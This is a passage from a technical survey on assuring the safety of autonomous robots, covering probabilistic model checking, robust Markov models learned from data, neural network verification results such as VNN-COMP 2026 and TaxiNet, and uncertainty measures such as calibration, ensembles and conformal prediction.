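A model checker makes this calculation for every state. Let p(s) be the lowest probability of harm starting from state s. It equals 1 if s is itself harmful, and otherwise

p(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · p(s′)

Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities, and the risk of a state is the risk of its safest action. Replacing "min" with "max" gives the highest probability of harm.

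The risks of different states depend on one another, often in loops, so tools commonly solve the equations by value iteration. The tool starts every harmless state at 0 and applies the formula repeatedly. After ten rounds, each state's number is the lowest probability of harm within ten steps, and further rounds raise it towards the true value. A tool that stops too soon therefore reports too low a risk. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, list several variants that researchers introduced to deal with accuracy and convergence problems.

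The highest probability of harm is useful when the robot does not control every choice. A modeller who does not know how likely a worker is to step into the aisle can leave that choice open, and the highest probability is then an upper limit however the worker behaves. The lowest probability is less useful alone, because a robot can reduce it to zero by staying on its charger. It is more useful to ask which policy gives the highest probability of reaching the goal without first entering a hazard, as in the example of a robot crossing a grid in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021).

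### Every state, or a sample of runs

The calculation described so far covers every state and every transition. When a model has a regular structure, compact encodings can make this feasible even for very large models. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite a study of the Bluetooth protocol that used Markov chains with more than 10¹⁰ states. According to *AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025), however, complete robot programs are usually too complex to check exhaustively.

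*Statistical model checking* simulates random runs of a model until there are enough to support a conclusion at the required confidence. One tool that uses this method translates a robot's behaviour tree, a model of its other programs and the messages between them into a network of Markov decision processes (MDPs). In a case study of a robot that handles objects, the tool found problems in the design, and a check took less than a second on consumer hardware. Its running time reportedly grows linearly with model size, while that of the existing method it was compared with grows exponentially.

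Sampling can miss rare events, as Henkel and colleagues acknowledge. If an unsafe entry has probability 0.001, there is about a 37% chance that a sample of 1,000 attempts will contain none. Estimating the probability to within a tenth of its value takes roughly 380,000 attempts, whereas the exhaustive method needed one multiplication. Sampling is also awkward when the model contains open choices, because a simulated run has to take one option and gives no information about the others. Kwiatkowska and colleagues find that sampling works particularly well for Markov chains over a limited period.

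### A robot that sees only the reading

An MDP assumes that the robot knows which state it is in. If a modeller includes the true dose in the state and computes the safest useful policy, that policy makes the robot turn back exactly when the dose is high. A real robot cannot follow this policy because it has only the detector's reading. A *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, separates the state from the observations, and its policies may use only the observations.

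The robot can use its observations to calculate how likely each state is. Before any reading, the chance of a high dose is 5%. After a low reading, it is 0.001 ÷ 0.951, or about 0.1%, assuming that the detector never gives a false alarm. The BDI agent would believe that the dose is low, whereas a robot using a POMDP has a probability that it can weigh against the value of the photograph or the penalty for taking another reading.

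This makes the problem much harder. Algorithms can solve an ordinary MDP in time that grows polynomially with its size. The best policy for a POMDP may have to remember an unlimited history. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* that finding this policy is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can do it in every case. Engineers therefore limit the policy's memory or the number of steps it looks ahead, or avoid the POMDP altogether.

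### Robots that plan with these models

Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe two projects that used probabilistic model checking on robots in the field, in both cases to choose actions.

*The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge et al., 2016) describes robots that worked in an office building and an elderly care home. Whenever a robot tried to travel between two neighbouring points on its map, it logged whether it succeeded and how long it took. Software turned these logs into an MDP, with probabilities that depended on the time of day, and solved it to find routes that were quick and likely to succeed. Over four deployments, the robots ran for a total of 104 days and covered 116 kilometres. The longest continuous run lasted 28 days.

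These figures describe the whole system, including automatic charging and software that restarted crashed programs. Hawes and colleagues do not compare the robots with and without the MDP planner, so the planner's contribution to the success is unknown. In the two 2015 deployments, the robots still made 2,288 attempts to recover from navigation failures, of which 900 succeeded.

Budd, Salavasidis and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Planning for AUV Data Harvesting from Smart Underwater Sensor Networks*, directly compared a computed policy with a hand-designed tour for an underwater vehicle that collected data from five sensors in Loch Ness. They used PRISM to compute the policy before the mission and stored it on the vehicle as a lookup table of about one gigabyte. The vehicle's position underwater was uncertain. To avoid a POMDP, they defined its location by which sensors it could communicate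 with. The hand-designed tour aimed to spend equal time at each sensor.

In one 75-minute mission each, the policy collected data worth 8,860 points and the tour collected data worth 5,256. One run of each is weak evidence, but 20 simulated repeats gave similar averages of 7,939 and 5,527. The policy's probabilities came from the same simulator, which favours the policy, although the team had tuned the simulator to match conditions in the loch. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of sensors, so the method would need changes for a large network.

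Both projects measured how much useful work the robots did, but neither compared a predicted probability of harm with how often harm occurred. The operator of the waste store needs that comparison.

### How wrong a model may be

Fisher considers such predictions weak evidence. He argues in his slides that all probabilistic models of real environments are wrong, often very wrong, and that "we don't know how wrong". Even small errors in the model can have huge effects with complex feedback controllers, such as those trained by deep reinforcement learning.

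The inspection robot's 18% chance of at least one unsafe entry in 200 attempts depends on the detector's 2% miss rate. Suppose that rate came from 100 trials in which the detector missed twice. The 95% Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 0.24% to 7.0%. The chance of at least one unsafe entry is then about 2% at the lower end and about 51% at the upper end. The operator might accept 2% but would surely refuse 51%, so reporting only the 18% would mislead her badly.

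But she can also use the interval to see how wrong the model could be because of the small sample. With 20 misses in 1,000 trials, the interval for the miss rate would narrow to between 1.2% and 3.1%, and the risk over 200 attempts to between 12% and 26%. Fisher's "we don't know" is too strong for this kind of error. His point about huge effects doesn't apply here either, because the risk is roughly proportional to the miss rate as long as the risk is small. It could well apply to a controller whose every action changes what it senses next, though the slides include no measurements.

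### A guarantee for every model in a set

Researchers have built this kind of interval into the models themselves. A *robust* MDP contains a whole set of possible probabilities, and the model checker assumes the worst of them:

p(s) = min over actions a of max over P in the set of Σ P(s, a, s′) · p(s′)

The robot picks the action, and an imaginary opponent then picks the probabilities that make harm most likely from a set of possible models. The resulting risk is an upper limit for every model in the set. In the simplest version, the *interval MDP*, each probability has a lower and an upper limit.

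Suppose the engineers have seldom used the long route out of the aisle. They know only that the chance of stalling in a high-dose spot is between 0.1% and 2%, the chance of a blockage between 5% and 20%, and the chance of getting out safely between 80% and 94%. The three probabilities must add up to 100%, so they cannot all take their upper limits. The algorithm therefore starts each outcome at its lower limit, which leaves 14.9% to distribute, and assigns this to the worst outcomes first. Stalling rises to its limit of 2%, and the remaining 13% raises blockage to 18%. The worst-case risk is 0.02 + 0.18 × 0.04 = 0.0272, or about 2.7%.

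If the engineers know the short route well and put its risk between 1.5% and 2.5%, its worst case is 2.5%. The robust policy therefore takes the short route, even though the long route has the lower best estimate of risk. This is often sensible for a safety-critical robot, but if those best estimates were right, the robot runs more than twice the risk it would have run on the long route.

Calculating the worst case takes little computation when each interval is independent of the others. Suilen and colleagues report that the computation time then grows polynomially with the size of the model, and that PRISM and Storm already include algorithms for robust MDPs.

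### Learning the set from data

The worst-case result is guaranteed only if the set contains the system's true transition probabilities. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the usual way to derive the set from data. Engineers count how often each action led to each next state and put a confidence interval around each frequency. They choose the intervals so that all of them contain the true values at once with a given confidence, such as 95%. The worst-case result then holds for the real system with the same confidence. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to every property that engineers can write in linear temporal logic.

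With 1,000 unknown probabilities, 95% confidence that every interval contains the true probability requires 99.995% confidence in each interval, which makes them all wider. If the robot has never tried an action, the intervals for that action's outcomes run from 0 to 1.

Engineers can recover some precision if they know that several probabilities have a common cause. Suppose they tested the detector ten times in each of ten aisles. Ten trials without a miss leave an upper limit of about 31% on the miss rate in one aisle. If the miss rate is the same everywhere, they can pool all 100 trials, and two misses in total give the upper limit of 7.0% used above. Schnitzer and colleagues extend this to probabilities that are related but not equal. In their example, a Mars rover communicates through two unreliable satellite channels, and its position determines how much it depends on each. Data from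 one position then narrow the estimates for others. They report substantially tighter results than with separate intervals. However, finding the best policy for a set with such links is NP-hard in general, so they enlarge the set to a simpler shape, which keeps the guarantee valid but makes it somewhat looser.

Galesloot and colleagues handle both uncertainty about the model and a hidden state. They assume that the true POMDP is one of a finite set and does not change during a run. Their algorithm finds the model in the set on which the current policy does worst, adjusts the policy to do better there, and repeats. In a small example, a robot must get past an obstacle that may be in any of three places. A policy designed for one place did badly in at least one of the others, hitting the obstacle at least once on average. The robust policy had at most about a 2% chance of hitting it in any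 of the three. The method handled sets of more than 100,000 models. It doesn't guarantee the best possible policy, but the worst-case figure it gives for a policy holds for every model in the set.

Looking far ahead is still difficult. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) presents a method for similar sets that is on average 14,537 times as fast as an earlier one on problems that both could finish. Its running time rises only slightly with the number of states and depends mainly on the number of steps. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) deals with robots that plan while they run, which generally cannot compute an exact robust answer. Its planner explores a sample of possible futures and uses the probability of those it left out to bound the error in its answer.

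### Dependence, drift and missing events

Fisher's objection still largely applies to errors that a confidence interval does not measure, such as dependence between readings. Suppose the engineers require two low readings before the robot enters. If misses are independent, the risk per attempt falls to 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00002, and the risk over 200 attempts is about 0.4%. If misses happen because the detector has drifted, the second reading repeats the error and the risk over 200 attempts is still 18%. An interval around the 2% does not show which case applies, because the miss rate for a single reading is 2% in both.

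Dependence can also make the 18% too high. Suppose 2% of detectors are faulty and miss every high dose, and the rest miss none. A robot's chance of at least one unsafe entry in 200 attempts is then only about 2%, but a robot with a faulty detector would make about ten unsafe entries. A hundred trials on one detector would show either no misses or a hundred, and neither result would help much in predicting how the next robot behaves. The learning methods don't remove this problem. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024), for example, treats each recorded step as an independent trial when it calculates its intervals. A modeller can add a "detector drifted" state, but she has to think of it and find data on how often it occurs.

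The 51% upper limit holds even if the miss rate varies between attempts, as long as it never exceeds 7.0%. But trials from last spring cannot show that the detector still performs as it did then. The STRANDS robots dealt with change by logging every journey and updating their model, which works when failures are frequent, obvious and mostly harmless. The inspection robot cannot detect when it has missed a high dose, and its operator cannot wait until it has made enough unsafe entries to update a model.

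Events missing from the model are the hardest to account for. Suilen and colleagues explain that, to keep the calculation manageable, researchers often assume that every model in the set allows the same transitions. If nobody included a flooded aisle, it has probability zero in all of them. The engineer can add a state for "anything else" and count it as harmful, but then she needs a probability for it. After 100 attempts without a surprise, the 95% interval for the probability of a surprise runs from 0 to about 3.6% per attempt. At the upper limit, the probability of at least one surprise in the next 200 attempts is more than 99.9%. She would need more than 70,000 attempts without a surprise to bring that figure down to 1%.

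## Verifying neural networks that perceive or act

The operator knows from the dose detector's 2% miss rate how often it fails, but not on which inputs. Engineers can sometimes find out which inputs make a neural network fail, because a trained network is a fixed calculation. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The weights and other constants set by training are the network's *parameters*.

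A verification problem consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The tool tries to prove that f(x) is in Y for every x in X. Suppose the inspection robot has a small steering network that receives the distances to the racks on its left and right. X could be every pair of distances in which the left rack is closer than 30 centimetres, and Y every steering command that does not turn left.

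### Bounds and branches

Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each anywhere between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

An engineer wants to prove that y is always below 1.5. The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, carries the lowest and highest possible values through each step. Both a − b and b − a lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the method treats the two ReLUs as unrelated, although they can never both give 1.

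The tool can improve the bound by splitting the problem into two cases. If a is at least as large as b, the second ReLU gives 0 and y = a − b. If b is larger, the first ReLU gives 0 and y = b − a. In both cases y is at most 1, so the claim holds.

In this method, called *branch and bound*, the tool computes bounds, splits the problem wherever they are too loose, and repeats the process on each part until it proves the property or finds a counterexample. As with an agent's beliefs, the number of cases can grow very quickly. If 300 neurons have sums that can be positive or negative, they could in principle produce more than 10⁹⁰ cases.

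Tighter bounds reduce the need to split. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never more than (x + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1, because a and b cancel. This proves the claim without splitting. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the most successful tools combine such linear bounds, computed on graphics processors, with branch and bound.

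### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an influential early tool, in 2017. They tried it on networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each of the system's 45 networks has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers describing the two aircraft, such as their speeds and the distance between them, and scores five possible turn advisories. Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write down X directly. One property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

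The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems, with networks ranging from about 100 to 138 million parameters. Whoever proposed a set of problems also chose its time limits, usually so that the whole set would take at most six hours. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, or 94%. Nearly a third of the problems came from one set, which used sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved 91% of the problems outside that set. The table gives its results on some of the sets.

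| Problem set | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
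| VGGNet-16 pictures | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Difficulty depends on more than network size. The tool solved every problem for the largest network, VGGNet-16, but left more than a third undecided for vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems let only a single pixel vary, which keeps X small. Transformers use *attention*, which multiplies computed quantities together and is hard to bound tightly.

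The shares for the CIFAR-100 and transformer sets also understate how well the tools do on ordinary pictures, because the designers removed problems that a basic method could solve. Ladner and colleagues report a separate experiment that used all 10,000 test pictures for each of six networks trained to be easy to verify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Only 5% of the checks remained undecided. One network classified 83.5% of small colour pictures correctly, and the tool proved for 66.0% that the right answer would survive any change of up to 2/255 of the brightness scale in every pixel. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly, and the tool proved that the right answer would survive such changes for 35.5%. An operator who wants that proof therefore has to accept a network that makes many more mistakes on undisturbed pictures.

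### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is *unsound* if it can report a proof of something false. The competition awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The organisers recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools. Agate had 955 of these faults, at least partly because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid. An invalid counterexample wastes an engineer's time, whereas a false proof could lead engineers to deploy an unsafe network. α,β-CROWN had one fault, on a set of problems in which the designers had hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. The published totals combine different kinds of fault, so they don't show whether this one was a false proof.

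A clean record is weak evidence that a tool is sound, because the organisers generally accept a claimed proof unless somebody produces a counterexample. SobolBox, for instance, estimates a network's range of outputs by sampling and searching, and its developer describes its positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers still counted 204 of them as correct. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. ACT may be right, but the designers of those problems had removed most of the pictures they could find counterexamples for, so errors could easily go unnoticed.

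Many verifiers model the network using exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs it rounds numbers. An input close to the boundary can therefore break a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that depends on a numerical tolerance no longer overturns a proof. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to output proofs that other programs can check. Regulators have good reason to want this too, because they would then have to trust only the checking program, which could be much simpler than the verifier.

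### The set nobody can write down

For a network that finds pedestrians in camera images, X should be the set of all images that show a pedestrian. Nobody can write down that set, a problem called the *specification gap*. Even a 32-by-32-pixel colour image contains 3,072 numbers, and no known formula separates the combinations that show a pedestrian from those that do not. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) describes the same problem for an aircraft landing by camera, where engineers lack a mathematical model relating the aircraft's position to its camera images.

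Most results on images therefore concern *local robustness*. An engineer takes a picture whose correct label she knows and defines X as every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small limit. The tool tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every picture in X. In the vision-transformer problems, the limit is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale.

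Such a proof rules out some failures caused by sensor noise or a deliberate attack. It does not cover the same pedestrian in the rain or in another coat, because those pictures differ from the original by far more than one step. Likewise, proofs about 500 photographs of drums leave open what the robot's rust detector will do with the next drum. (Detecting that a picture is unlike the training data is a separate task.)

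Designers can choose regions with more physical meaning. One set of problems in the competition covers the pictures a camera would take if it moved or turned slightly indoors, and three tools solved 99 of the 100. But the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, much smaller than the vibration expected on a moving robot.

### TaxiNet and the closed loop

A network that is robust on every test image can still steer a vehicle off the road through a series of small errors, and it can make a large error that the vehicle corrects a moment later. *Closed-loop verification* therefore covers the network, the controller and the vehicle's movement together. A verification tool starts with a set of possible positions and bounds the network's possible outputs, then the controller's commands. It uses the equations of motion to bound the next positions, and repeats. If the bounds at one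 step are wider than necessary, the excess carries over to the next, so they can become too wide to prove anything.

Researchers have often studied this problem with TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that looks at the runway through a camera on an aircraft's wing. It estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline, in metres, and its heading error θ, in degrees. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives the steering angle as

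φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

and the movement as

p ← p + v Δt sin θ  
θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

Here v is the speed, Δt is the length of a time step, and L is a fixed length of the aircraft. An aircraft 5 metres off the centreline with a heading error of 10 degrees should steer at −8.1 degrees.

These equations are easy to analyse if p and θ are known, but the network has to estimate them from camera images. One solution is to assume a limit on the error in these estimates. If they were always within 0.5 metres and 2 degrees of the truth, the steering angle would be off by at most 0.74 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 2 = 1.25 degrees. A tool could then check every angle between −9.35 and −6.85 degrees without analysing any images. The result would hold for any camera and network whose estimates stayed within these limits.

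But the assumed limit may be false. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues studied a version of TaxiNet with average errors of about 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees, so a true limit would have to be much wider than the one above. They point out that earlier summaries of this kind had either no proof that they covered the real perception errors or only a probabilistic one.

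Păsăreanu and colleagues instead replaced the camera and network with a table of how often the network makes each error. They sorted headings into three classes and counted the network's answers on 11,108 images. Of the 7,035 images whose true heading was in the middle class, the network classified 67.5% correctly and put 30.4% in one neighbouring class and 2.1% in the other. (*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), which also treats TaxiNet as a classifier, sets the limits of the middle class at about 11.7 degrees either side of straight ahead.) The team used these percentages as the probabilities in a Markov chain, which the model checker PRISM could analyse.

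The table's size does not depend on how many parameters the network has, and Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images. But they assume that the images represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, and that those conditions do not change. The Markov chain also draws each error independently, given the aircraft's position, whereas real errors may depend on one another, as they do in a drifting dose detector. A shadow that misleads the network in one frame will probably mislead it in the next, and a run of similar errors can push an aircraft much further off course than the same number of unrelated ones.

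The choice of property also matters. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) gives Boeing's main requirement as staying within 1.5 metres of the centreline at all times. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated the probability of deviating by more than 8 metres, which takes the aircraft off the taxiway. *SAVER* (2024) uses a purely statistical method to check whether an aircraft that starts 5 metres off the centreline is within 1 metre of it after taxiing 100 metres, with random noise added to every pixel. With 381 simulated runs, the method estimates the probability of this to within 0.1 at 99.9% confidence. The aircraft did not meet the 90% target probability.

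Another way to replace the camera is to train a second network to generate images of the runway from a given position. The 2021 study used such a generator, with two extra inputs to represent the variation between images taken from the same place. Joining the generator to TaxiNet forms a single network that takes a position and returns a steering command, so engineers can again describe X in metres and degrees. The specification gap remains because the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, which may differ from what a camera would record.

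### Whether perception can only be checked statistically

In *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) wrote that engineers might formally verify a control module, but that verification of neural perception modules "would necessarily be statistical". Local robustness proofs are exceptions, but they cover so little that a defender of the claim could reasonably dismiss them. Recent work on closed loops is a harder test of the claim.

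In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett examined a car that must brake before it reaches a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a camera image, and another chooses how hard to brake, 20 times a second. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. They replaced the camera with a published generator of greyscale images, then proved 6,536 cells safe and found a collision in each of the other 3,464. Some of those starts may be too close and too fast for any braking to prevent a collision. An earlier method by Cai and colleagues had left 3,868 cells undecided.

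First, the procedure simulates many starting points in each cell to look for collisions. For the remaining cells, it computes bounds forwards in time and splits the problem where they are too loose. If that fails, it also works backwards from the collision to show that the car cannot get from the positions it may have reached to one where it hits the obstacle. The backward step produced 3,774 of the 6,536 proofs. The whole analysis took 1,043 hours on an H100, a powerful graphics processor. About 1,030 of those hours went on cells the earlier method had not resolved.

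They then repeated the study in colour, using their own image generator, which has extra inputs for physical conditions such as lighting. The guarantee is easier to interpret because it covers a stated range of these conditions. After 550 hours, they had resolved more than 80% of the cells, and nearly all of the rest had yet to be analysed.

Taken literally, the 2020 claim is therefore wrong, because these proofs cover perception networks working in a loop, for every image the generator can produce from the stated conditions. However, Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generator on simulated pictures, and they state that nothing formally guarantees that its images match a camera's. They judged the generator's accuracy by comparing its output with simulated pictures kept out of training. The claim still holds in a weaker form. The argument from a real street to a safe car includes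 at least one step that rests on measurement, and that step can fail in the ways any sample can.

Some verification tools also switch to statistical methods when a network is too large, but these methods give only probabilistic guarantees. Ladner and colleagues describe two such tools.

### Distance from the largest models

The perception network in the colour braking study had 98,000 parameters. Akinwande and colleagues also tried the benchmark's original attention network, which had 1.73 million. In about ten hours of computing, they could verify 10 cells with the larger network and 120 with the smaller one. At that rate, verifying all 10,000 cells with the larger network would take more than a year on one processor. But its average error in distance was 0.17 metres, less than half the smaller network's 0.38, so a developer may have to choose between a more accurate network and one that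 can be verified. The generator can also be an obstacle, since the problem did not fit in the processor's memory with an older colour generator of 3.86 million parameters.

End-to-end models turn images directly into movements, and many are far larger than the networks described above. OpenVLA, an open-source model for controlling robot arms released in 2024, has 7 billion parameters. That is about 4,000 times as many as the attention network in the braking study and about 50 times as many as the competition's largest network, for which the proofs cover only small changes to particular pictures. Few makers of commercial driving systems publish parameter counts.

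Faster tools alone would not close this gap. The braking study needed a generator for one simulated road with one obstacle, but a city driving model would need a generator that covers several cameras, other road users and all kinds of weather. Engineers would also have to show that the generator's output resembles the real city. If a single network turns images directly into steering commands, they have no intermediate estimate, such as distance to an obstacle, for which they can assume an error limit or count mistakes.

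Developers can avoid part of the problem by giving a network simpler inputs. In the waste store, the network that steers between the racks can take a few laser distances as input, so engineers can verify it, like ACAS Xu, for every distance in the robot's operating range. The rust detector needs photographs. Engineers can prove its robustness around sample pictures, but they have to estimate from data how often it misses rust, or guard against its errors with a separate check.

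## Measuring how unsure the system is

The rust detector attaches a score to each answer, such as "rust, 0.95". Nothing in the network ensures that an answer with this score has a 95% chance of being right, though an operator could easily read it that way. The network computes one number for each possible answer, and a function called *softmax* turns the numbers into positive scores that add up to 1. If the numbers are 3 for rust and 0 for no rust, the score for rust is e³ ÷ (e³ + e⁰), or about 0.95. Training raises the score of the correct answer on the training photographs, often until nearly all of these scores are close to 1, even if the network does much worse on new photographs. The scores for rust and no rust also add up to 1 when the photograph shows something unrelated, such as a glove.

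### Calibration

A network is *calibrated* if its scores match how often it is right. Suppose engineers collect 200 new photographs for which the detector's scores are all about 0.95. A calibrated detector would get about 190 of them right. If it gets only 160 right, its accuracy is 80% and it is overconfident. The engineers can correct this by dividing the network's numbers by a constant before applying softmax. If those numbers are 3 and 0, dividing them by 2.2 lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.80. The detector still gives the same answers, but its scores now match its accuracy.

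A network can also get better at choosing answers without becoming better calibrated. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) examines models that predict what a person is about to do from the first moments of a movement. Ranking the likely actions better did not necessarily make the models' confidence more reliable.

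Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. If 5% of the drums are rusty, a detector that outputs 0.05 for every drum is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell rusty drums from sound ones. Calibration is also averaged over conditions, so a detector can be overconfident in dim aisles and underconfident in bright ones and still be calibrated overall.

### Ensembles and unfamiliar inputs

Even a calibrated score of 0.6 does not show whether the uncertainty comes from a blurred photograph or from training data that contained no drum like this one. Blur causes aleatory uncertainty, which more training would not remove, while the gap in the training data causes epistemic uncertainty.

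An *ensemble* helps to separate the two. Engineers train several networks for the same job, each from a different random starting point, and compare their scores. Suppose five networks all give the blurred drum 0.6. For a drum with an unusual coating they give 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.05, which also average about 0.6. If pᵢ is the score from network i and p̄ is the average score, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

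The left side is the total uncertainty about a yes-or-no answer. The first term on the right is the uncertainty within the individual networks, which approximates the aleatory part. The second term is the disagreement between the networks, which approximates the epistemic part. The total is 0.24 for both drums, but it splits into 0.24 + 0 for the blurred drum and 0.06 + 0.18 for the coated drum. Training on more coated drums should reduce the 0.18, but reducing the uncertainty about the blurred drum requires a better photograph.

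However, networks trained on the same data can have the same weakness and agree on a wrong answer. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built an ensemble that took less computing by asking one language model each question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt. In some cases the model never chose the correct option, so that option scored zero. The method still needed 20 times as much computing as a single query.

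An *out-of-distribution detector* examines the input instead of the answer, and raises an alarm if the input seems unfamiliar. One common type uses a network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, then measures how far a new photograph's list is from the nearest lists in the training data. Engineers might set the alarm at a distance that only 1% of familiar photographs exceed. The distance reflects epistemic uncertainty from a lack of similar examples, but not aleatory uncertainty. A new sticker may also set off the alarm even if it has no effect on the rust detector. A similar check on the dose detector would miss a drift that produces wrong but ordinary readings.

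### Turning past errors into a margin

*Conformal prediction* uses the system's past errors to calculate how much room the robot should leave for error, which none of the measures above does. For example, if the robot predicts where a worker will be one second from now, this method can be used to set how far it should stay from that spot.

1. Engineers collect n past cases that they did not use to train the predictor.
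2. For each case they measure the error, here the distance between the predicted and the actual position.
3. They sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. They choose an acceptable chance of a miss, α, and take the error ranked ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This error is the margin.

With n = 99 and α = 0.05, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.4 metres, the robot keeps an extra 0.4 metres away from the predicted position.

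If the new case is like the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all 100 errors are sorted by size. It exceeds the margin only if it is among the five largest, so it falls within the margin with probability at least 95%. This holds however bad the predictor is, because larger errors produce a wider margin.

The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. About one in 40 calibration sets of 99 examples would give a margin that covers fewer than 90% of new cases. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a slightly stricter threshold so that their target held with 99% probability over the choice of calibration set.

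A robot usually has to plan further ahead. Suppose it predicts the worker's position at 50 time steps, and all 50 predictions must fall within their margins with probability at least 95%. The chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so it is enough to limit the chance of a miss at each step to 5% ÷ 50 = 0.1%. With n recorded walks, the rank ⌈(n + 1) × 0.999⌉ must not exceed n, so n must be at least 999. With exactly 999 walks, each margin is the largest error recorded at that step, so a single odd walk can determine it.

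*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) used a bound of this kind to steer a simulated mobile robot and a simulated car around other agents, and noted that the resulting regions might be larger than necessary. Errors at neighbouring steps tend to occur together, but the sum does not account for this. Engineers can instead record only the largest error in each walk and apply the four steps to those errors. Ninety-nine walks are then enough, but the robot has to use the same margin for every predicted moment, even though predictions further ahead are usually less accurate.

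A planner can use these margins as required clearance. In *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025), the robot can occupy a location only when every predicted obstacle is farther away than the margin for that time. The robot can therefore wait for a worker to pass instead of treating the whole aisle as closed.

### When new cases differ from old ones

The argument about ranks assumes that the new case and the old ones are *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information. Independent cases from the same unchanging source satisfy this. Interval Markov models learned from data need a similar assumption.

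Suppose engineers recorded the 99 walks during the day, but people hurry at night, which makes every error 50% larger. The 0.4-metre margin then covers only walks whose daytime error would have been below about 0.27 metres. If 80 of the 99 walks had errors that small, coverage falls from 95% to about 80%, and the calculation does not show the operator this drop.

The robot can also cause the change itself. A smaller margin lets it drive closer to people, who then step aside, and this changes the prediction errors. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated this with a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. They deliberately used a predictor that did not account for the pedestrian's reaction. The target coverage was 90%, but with margins based on fixed calibration data, coverage fell to nearly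 zero. Recalibrating after each change of plan also failed in the early rounds, because the new data always described the pedestrian's response to the previous plan.

Their remedy is to add an allowance for the next change of plan:

new margin ≥ current margin from data + β × size of the change in plan

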